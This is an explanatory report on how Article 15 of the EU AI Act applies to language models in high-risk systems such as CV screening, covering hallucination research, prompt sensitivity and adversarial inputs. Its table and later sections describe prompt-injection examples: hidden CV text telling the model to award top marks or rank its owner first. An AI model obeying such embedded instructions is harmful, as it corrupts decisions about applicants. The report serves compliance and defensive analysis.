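# Robustness of language-model components in high-risk AI systems: hallucination, prompt sensitivity and adversarial inputs

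## High-risk AI systems and what the law asks of a language model inside one

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes either no requirements or only some disclosure duties on most systems. The high-risk category falls between these two groups. It covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan, and systems that a product such as a medical device depends on for its safety. Companies may sell high-risk systems in the EU only if the systems meet a list of requirements. Article 15 contains the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

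Some high-risk systems now contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use it to read documents, extract facts, score applications or write summaries. It fails in ways that a database query does not. It can produce a plausible statement that is false or that the source document does not support (hallucination). Its output can change when someone rewords or reformats the input without changing the meaning (prompt sensitivity). People can also write text that steers it away from its task (adversarial inputs).

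### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. Companies have to classify their own systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes for them. The first route applies when the AI system is a product or the safety component of one, and that product is covered by a product-safety law listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Neither route depends on how sophisticated the technology is, so a CV sorter built on a small statistical model is as high-risk as one built on the newest language model.

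The EU narrowed the product route in July 2026 through an amending law usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A component that serves only user assistance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The new definition would therefore exclude a language model that answers questions about a device's warranty, but not one whose wrong answer could injure a patient.

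Recruitment systems fall under the second route, Annex III, which lists systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft guidelines clearly cover tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. A tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even where a human makes it, according to Angene's (2026) summary of the draft, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that the exemptions never cover profiling, which in EU data-protection law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Scoring applicants from their CVs very likely meets this definition.

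Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a company markets a general assistant built on a language model as useful for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude hiring. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose then includes high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable, so the assistant is high-risk. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not change this if the advertising showed the assistant sorting CVs. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

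### Who carries the duties, and for what

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For example, if a software company builds a job-application screening system on a language model rented from another company and sells the system to employers, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The Act also calls the software company a downstream provider because it integrates a model into its own system.

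A deployer may take on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case may apply to an HR department that buys a general chat assistant and prompts it to rank job applicants.

Article 15 refers to systems throughout, and a model is only one part of a system, alongside the user interface, the databases and the software that prepares inputs and checks outputs. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), written by its research service while the Act was still a proposal, concludes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole, so a system with an imperfectly secured model can still comply if other measures keep the risk down. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence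 Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis of Article 15, agrees that the law regulates the system but argues that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results.

The two positions are compatible because the whole system can be judged on evidence from its parts, but combining that evidence is difficult. If three successive stages each handled 95% of applications correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 86% of applications would pass through all three without an error. Errors in a chain of language-model calls are unlikely to be independent, because a false fact extracted at the start is passed to every later stage, so the provider also has to test the assembled system.

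The model's supplier also has duties under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Nolte and colleagues found that this chapter requires cybersecurity only for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", and does not require robustness for any general-purpose model. A downstream provider therefore cannot assume that the supplier is legally required to keep the model stable when the wording of its input varies.

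### When the requirements apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the dates were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The Commission had wanted the new date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most of the standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one as published,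 on quality management.

Systems already on the market get a grace period. If the provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital on the grace period gives no example of a significant change. If a provider rents its language model, the supplier may replace the model behind the same interface, and the screening system may then score people differently even though its provider has not changed any code. It is unsettled whether that is a change in the system's design.

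The amendment also lets the Commission exempt products from parts of Articles 9 to 15 where a sectoral law already gives equal protection, and it removes machinery from the Act's direct requirements. Neither change affects recruitment.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The text, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, has five paragraphs. The 2026 amendments left its wording alone.

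Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that providers must design and develop a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues derive its meaning from neighbouring articles, under which the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the acknowledged state of the art, and some residual risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle" either. They suggest reading consistency as low variance, assessed by measuring accuracy or robustness repeatedly over a period and checking how far the results scatter around their mean. The acceptable amount of scatter depends on the context, and they leave the figure to future standards.

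**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission, working with bodies that specialise in measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on providers.

**Paragraph 3** requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use given to the deployer. It sets no minimum level. The Act also doesn't define accuracy, which in the machine-learning literature usually means the share of predictions that are correct. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the phrase "relevant accuracy metrics" that the law uses the term more broadly to mean good performance at the task, and that it leaves the choice of metric to the provider. They add that the technical documentation must report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers may be tempted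 to choose a flattering accuracy metric, which can also make a system look more robust because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed inputs.

**Paragraph 4** covers robustness and requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

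Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs of later operation. A screening system would have this problem if it retrained on the careers of people hired through its own shortlists, because it would have no such data on the people it had rejected. The rule is not aimed at the many language-model components that do not retrain in use. But Nolte and colleagues note that a fixed model can change its surroundings, and that paragraph 1 may then still require the provider to act. For example, once applicants find out what a CV scorer rewards, they rewrite their CVs, and the next year's CVs no longer resemble those the provider tested it on.

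**Paragraph 5**, on cybersecurity, requires the system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address attacks on training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". "Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning, and Nolte and colleagues would limit it to flaws that make the other attacks possible.

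Their central claim is that the Act's robustness paragraph (paragraph 4) covers unintentional disturbance, while its cybersecurity paragraph (paragraph 5) covers deliberate attack. In machine learning, robustness includes both. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has manipulated, and non-adversarial robustness concerns noise and data that drift away from what the model saw in training. On this reading, only non-adversarial robustness falls under paragraph 4, and adversarial robustness falls under paragraph 5. The drafting history supports this. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act and a 2020 Commission white paper both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission's first draft of the law moved it under cybersecurity.

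No court has confirmed this reading, and it fits poorly with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act. That law counts accidental causes as cyber threats too, yet a certificate under it can serve as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Digital Omnibus has since added a second route, under which systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also count as compliant with that part. Neither route covers accuracy or robustness, so a provider has to know which paragraph of Article 15 applies to a given failure.

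The standard also differs. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues treat this difference as meaningful and attribute it to providers having more control over faults in their own systems and operating environments than over attackers who keep adapting their methods.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. Its input, the prompt, is a single sequence of tokens. In a screening system, the prompt might contain the provider's instructions, followed by the job description and the full text of a CV. The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. It can draw only on these tokens and on what training has stored in its parameters.

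From this sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If z(i) is the score of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer can usually choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

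Suppose the text so far is "The applicant managed a team of" and the only possible continuations are "three", "five" and "two", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and under 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most likely token each time. A lower temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable, but not more truthful. If the team size in the CV is two, the most likely token, "three", is wrong at every temperature.

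All three failures can arise from this procedure. It has no separate step that checks whether a statement is true. Every token in the prompt can affect the probabilities, including line breaks, the order of the sections and the choice between two synonyms. The model also receives its instructions and the documents in a single sequence. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to distinguish them, but nothing in the model guarantees that it won't follow a sentence in a CV as an instruction.

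Retrieval and tool use are two common ways to extend what a language-model component can do. With retrieval, other software first searches a collection of documents and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training. With tool use, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to query a database or send an email, and the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result back into the prompt. Both can make answers better informed, but they also bring in text that the provider did not write. With tool use, the software may also act on a bad output.

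### The running example: screening job applications

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), by Italian academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, divides application screening into five stages. Parsing turns a free-form CV and job description into structured fields such as employer, dates and qualifications. Representation converts those fields into a form a computer can compare, usually a vector, which is a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Scoring measures how well each applicant matches the job, either by comparing the applicant's vector with the job's or by asking a language model for a rating. Shortlisting ranks applicants by score, and in the final stage a human recruiter decides.

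Older systems matched by weighted keyword overlap, which is crude but easy to inspect. Most published work now uses vectors from smaller language models. A few recent systems hand several stages to one large model in a single prompt. Punzi and colleagues warn that this makes conformity much harder to assess, because the intermediate results an auditor would want may never exist separately. They concentrate on the hardest case, in which the provider uses another company's large model without further training. The running example here also uses such a model, but keeps the stages separate.

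A language model can be used at any of the first four stages, and all three failures can occur at each. The examples in the table are invented and do not show how often the failures occur.

| Stage | Hallucination | Prompt sensitivity | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The model supplies a graduation year that the CV does not contain | A two-column layout attaches the dates of one job to another; the same CV in one column parses correctly | Invisible text in the CV instructs the model to record ten years' experience |
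| Representation | The model assigns a standard skill label that nothing in the CV supports | "Led a team" and "was team leader" produce different skill labels | The applicant pastes the job advertisement into the CV in white type to make the two vectors more alike |
| Scoring | The written reason for a score cites a certificate the applicant never mentioned | The score moves when the provider lists the same criteria in another order | A hidden sentence tells the model to award the highest mark |
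| Shortlisting | A comparative summary credits one applicant with another's experience | The ranking depends on the order in which the applicants appear in the prompt | One CV contains an instruction to place its owner first |

The entry for hallucination at the representation stage applies only where a generative model translates a CV into standard skill terms before the comparison. A model that only turns text into a vector can produce a poor vector, but it produces no statements that could be false. Shortlisting needs no language model if the software only sorts by score. At the fifth stage a recruiter decides, but they see the ranking and perhaps a fluent summary, and may have no sign that these are based on a parsing error.

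### Where the three failures fall in Article 15

Hallucination is mainly an accuracy problem, so it falls under paragraphs 1 and 3, though they fit it only loosely. Accuracy metrics work best where each case has one right answer, such as a graduation year, but a summary can be right in many ways and wrong in one clause. A provider might also declare an excellent figure for its ranking while the written reasons beside the ranking are often false. Paragraph 3 doesn't expressly require a separate figure for the reasons, though recruiters will rely on them. Hallucination can also be a robustness problem under paragraph 4. If the parser invents a year and passes it to the scorer, that is an error within the system, which the system as a whole must withstand as far as possible.

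Prompt sensitivity fits best under paragraph 4, since applicants laying out their CVs in different ways is a clear case of interaction with natural persons. The duty to perform consistently, in paragraph 1, may match prompt sensitivity only in wording. Variance over a period, the measure that Nolte and colleagues propose, would not catch a system that treats two equivalent CVs differently today and repeats the same unfairness next month. The usual robustness test can miss it too. If reformatting turns ten correct decisions into wrong ones and ten wrong ones into correct ones, overall accuracy stays the same even though the template changed the result for twenty people.

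Paragraph 5 is the obvious provision for adversarial inputs, but its wording fits attacks on image classifiers, where much of the vocabulary comes from, better than attacks on language models. It does not name the most important attack here, prompt injection, in which someone places misleading instructions in text that the model will process. Prompt injection should still be covered. A model that obeys a hidden instruction is doing what its developers trained it to do, but its output is wrong for the system's purpose and so should count as a "mistake". Nolte and colleagues also read the list of attacks as non-exhaustive, and they treat the related practice of jailbreaking, getting a model to ignore its safety rules, as a cybersecurity matter. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply, because the employer invited the applicant to submit a CV. That invitation probably covers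 applying for the job but not giving instructions to the scoring model, though the Act does not spell this out.

Intent is the weakest point in the division between paragraphs 4 and 5. A CV may contain invisible keywords because the applicant wanted to cheat, because a paid CV service added them without asking, or because a template left them behind. The file and its effect on the score are the same in each case. If intent decides which paragraph applies, the provider cannot tell from the input which standard to meet, and the stricter wording, oddly, covers the accidental case. It is also doubtful that providers have more control over accidental causes here, because they control the wording of their own prompts but not how thousands of applicants write about themselves. It would be prudent to design for the stricter standard and handle hidden or instruction-like text in the same way whatever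 its origin.

Paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. This matters for prompt injection because some of the protection may have to come from people who check what the model was given. According to the European Commission's 2023 study, measures outside the model can make up for weaknesses within it, but this may not always work, and some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

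## Why language models produce false statements

### Factual errors and faithfulness errors on one CV

A hallucinated statement is a factual error if it conflicts with the world, and a faithfulness error if it conflicts with the text in the model's prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also counts conflicts with the instructions as faithfulness errors.

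Suppose a CV lists a degree finished in 2014 and three jobs, held from 2014 to 2018, from 2018 to 2019 and from 2019 to the present. It mentions no certificates. The parser adds a project-management certificate, changes the degree date to 2016 and omits the middle job. The certificate and the date are faithfulness errors, because the CV does not mention the certificate and gives a different date. The certificate would be a faithfulness error even if the applicant did hold one. The missing job is harder to classify, because an omission is not a statement. But it breaks an instruction to list every job, and it leads to a false statement if a later stage reports that the applicant was out of work for a year.

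A factual error about the same CV would involve outside knowledge. The CV does not include the level of the applicant's diploma, and the scorer might describe it as an entry-level course when it is an advanced one.

When the model is given the source document, faithfulness matters more than factual accuracy. A CV parser should report what the applicant wrote, even if it is false. References and original documents can then be used to check whether it is true. Faithfulness errors are also easier to find, because anyone can compare the output with the CV. Factual errors matter most in scoring, where the model may have to judge whether a foreign degree is equivalent to the one the job requires.

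Some misleading outputs would pass both comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal critique of how regulators treat hallucination, includes oversimplification and the merging of separate facts among its types of hallucination. A summary that calls this applicant a frequent job changer might pass a fact-check and still lose them an interview. Li and colleagues argue that a narrow accuracy figure doesn't capture such distortions, and that improving the figure can lead people to trust the output too much.

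### How pretraining leads to errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to give high probability to the text in a very large collection. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

According to the best-known theory of hallucination, pretraining creates errors even when every sentence in the training text is true, and the usual way of testing models then causes those errors to persist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, set out this theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026.

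The first part of their argument compares writing with judging. A model that writes only valid text could also be used to recognise valid text, so if recognising is hard, writing must be at least as hard. To make this precise, they divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then set up a judging task in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

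err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of items it mislabels in the judging task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

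The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it sometimes generates it. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability, and the missing probability must be elsewhere. When δ is small, it can't be above the 1/|E| threshold, because the totals there match. Valid texts below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must be on errors.

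A birthday that never appears in the training text illustrates the bound. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It mislabels every valid item and no errors, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%. In a less extreme case, with 5% of items mislabelled and δ at 0.01, at least 8.7% of the outputs would be errors.

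A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because δ would be large, since people who write about birthdays usually state them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling it would improve the model's fit to the training text, so training would tend to correct it. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

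### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the judging error with something that can be counted. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and ln is the natural logarithm.

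The singleton rate estimates how much the training data has missed, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If 20 of a naturalist's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has a roughly 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, many facts seen once in the training data imply many facts never seen, and a calibrated base model will spread its probability over wrong answers to questions about those facts.

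For example, Kalai and colleagues expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts when the singleton rate is 20%. Their bound approaches 20% for very large collections. With δ = 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples and only about 8% for one million. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

Most job applicants' details appear online once or never, so a provider should not let a model fill in a missing graduation year from memory. Models can also get facts wrong about people with a public record. The researcher Martin Monperrus has asked a series of models for his biography. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, gave two incorrect facts, while GPT-5.2 gave none in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave none in February 2026, though one biography is too small a test to rank models.

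The singleton bound assumes that nothing in the question helps to determine the answer, so it does not apply to a graduation year given in a CV in the prompt. The general bound can cover prompts, but a model can learn to judge whether a CV supports a statement. The judging error, and therefore the bound, can then be close to zero.

Kalai and colleagues also discuss causes that better fit faithfulness errors. A model may be poor at a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word and correctly counted one. Errors can also arise when an input differs from the training text, as a CV in an unfamiliar national format would, or when the model repeats mistakes in that text.

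### Why a test can reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score however small p is. A model that never abstained would therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstained when uncertain, and developers tune their models to score well.

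"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit under a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai et al. argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main leaderboards continued to reward guesses.

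Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question and to make wrong answers cost t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is greater than 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the probability of being right, p, exceeds the target, t.

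For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 90% it earns an average of 0, and at 80% it loses an average of 1 point.

The effect on a parser can be large. Suppose it has to fill 100 fields, with a 98% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 50% chance on the other 40. Under ordinary grading, it averages 78.8 points if it fills every field and 58.8 if it leaves the 40 doubtful ones blank. With t = 0.9, it averages −112 if it fills every field and 48 if it leaves the doubtful ones blank.

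Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target t written into the instructions, because if it is hidden, no single model can be best for every possible penalty. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies too much between applications for a general benchmark. The provider of a screening system knows the application, so it can set t by comparing the harm of an invented certificate with the cost of having someone check a blank field.

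The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is convincing, but the survey of benchmarks does not show that changing the scoring would change the models. Training experiments have had mixed results. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in twelve small runs using Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by (1 − t). None of the variations produced a clear gain, although a separately trained component that decided which answers to release did better on one of two datasets. They note that the rule creates an incentive but does not give the model an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right.

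### How a model comes to answer when it should abstain

A model may contain information that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer, SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has multi-step questions where one of the necessary documents may be missing. SQuAD 2.0 is the most similar to asking a model for a graduation year that a CV does not give.

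They measured each model's preference between answering and abstaining just before it produced its first token. They took the highest score the model gave to any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score it gave to any token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". This margin predicts an answer if it is zero or more and an abstention if it is negative. The prediction matched what the model wrote in 97.6% of cases.

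When one answerable and one unanswerable question were chosen at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues examined the components that produce the scores. Such a model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block that transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with pressure to keep the gates open and once with pressure to close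 them. The gates that did not follow this pressure identified the components that mattered, a median of 5.2% of the total.

Components that favour answering tended to come early in the models, and their contributions accumulated through about the first 80% of the layers. Components that favour abstaining acted mostly after that, and were often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers strengthened the abstaining components by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with extreme strengthening, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

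Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, which complicates this account. The removal flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the components also carrying much of the distinction between the two types of question, which collapses without them.

The models also abstained on 32% of answerable questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have learned to guess whenever they can. The ten models wrongly answered and wrongly abstained at similar rates, so their main weakness was in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A simple classifier based on the identified components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, which suggests that the models contain usable information that their outputs do not reflect. The study examines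 false statements only where the material contains no answer, so it may help to explain an invented certificate but not a date that the parser misread.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several theorems that seem to show that no language model can avoid hallucination depend on assumptions that a screening system need not meet, so a provider cannot defend a poor result by citing these theorems alone.

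In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the probability of true statements that are absent from the training data. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to prompts but limits it to base models. As a counterexample to any wider claim, they describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no available answer.

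Giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They assume that few of these unseen statements are true and that nothing indicates which ones. Suppose at most a thousand of a million unseen statements are true. Any new statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so a model that produces new statements 10% of the time has an expected hallucination rate of at least 9.99%, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

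The theorem does not carry over directly to a screening system that summarises CVs, even though a CV summary is almost always a new statement. The theorem's setting has no varying prompt, whereas a CV in the prompt gives a very good indication of which new statements are true. The assumption that produces the result therefore no longer holds when answers are taken from a supplied document. Das and Srivastava expect their conclusions to hold in more realistic settings, which is plausible for questions answered from memory.

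Another argument comes from the theory of computation. Some yes-or-no questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no general solution, so any system that must answer all of them will sometimes be wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that may abstain. Such a system can avoid every false answer, at worst by never answering, but in some domains no program can avoid false answers and still answer all the questions one would want it to. For example, no program can answer yes to every statement provable in a standard theory of arithmetic and no to every statement the theory refutes. Imamura presents this as a worst-case limit on coverage, not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

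Whether a two-page CV contains a graduation year is a different kind of question, and no theorem here forces a parser to invent a year if it can leave the field blank. But no theorem guarantees that a given model will leave it blank either, so how often models invent facts in practice has to be measured. A parser that leaves too many fields blank is also of little use to a recruiter.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

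*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), published in March by the company Kamiwaza AI, is the largest recent measurement of hallucination when models answer from supplied documents. Roig tested 35 open-weight models. Software generated the documents from a database using templates, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance and no human or language model had to grade the results. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about optional fields that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was invented.

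With 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of such questions, and other leading models did so for 5% to 7%. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was nearly three times as high. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could accept that much text exceeded 10%. A single CV is far shorter than these prompts, so the results are more relevant to a system that compares applicants by putting many CVs into one prompt.

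Setting the temperature to zero, a common choice for factual work, gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But most models fabricated less at higher temperatures, and some were far more likely to repeat text endlessly at zero.

Models that were good at finding facts in documents did not always avoid inventing facts that were missing. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (January 2026), an earlier study that used the same method, gave ten models 128,000 tokens of documents. Each of its four question sets had 150 questions whose answers were in the documents and 150 whose answers were not. The results for five of the models follow.

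| Model | Facts correctly found | Missing facts invented |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% | 19.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost as good as GLM-4.5 at finding facts, but it invented missing ones about eight times as often. A provider that chose a parser by its success on complete CVs could easily pick the wrong model. GLM-4.6 also did worse than GLM-4.5 on both measures, so newer versions are not necessarily safer.

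The most widely quoted figures for summaries come from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which has models summarise articles from an unpublished collection. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports that, on the current collection in March 2026, 10.4% of summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained information that was not in the original. The blog is a weak source, and suppliers have released newer models since, but the figures indicate that leading commercial models were adding unsupported material to about one summary in ten on a test that Vectara designed to be difficult.

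None of these tests uses CVs or patient records. A rate per question also understates the risk per person. If the parser looks for five items that a CV does not contain, and invents each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, about 10% of such CVs will get at least one false entry. At 6%, which is within the range of Roig's leading models, the share rises to about 27%.

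## Preventing and catching false statements

A CV passes through several steps before a recruiter sees any result, and a provider can prevent or catch false statements at each one. The safeguards below follow that order. Each misses errors that another may catch, and nearly all of them require extra model calls or somebody's time.

### Fixed fields with a quotation for every value

The easiest safeguard is to limit what the model is asked to produce. The provider gives the model the CV and a schema, which is a list of named fields with the kind of value each may hold, instead of asking for a description of the applicant. For each field, the model returns either a blank or a value with the words from the CV that support it. Software or a person can then compare each value with the CV.

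*JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of career histories extracted from CVs, includes a real instruction of this kind. The model has to return a single object in JSON, a common text format for named fields, and copy each job title exactly as the applicant wrote it. A separate field holds a standardised title, preferably from ESCO, the EU's classification of occupations and skills. This separation is useful because software can look for the copied title in the CV, whereas the standardised title is an inference and often won't appear there.

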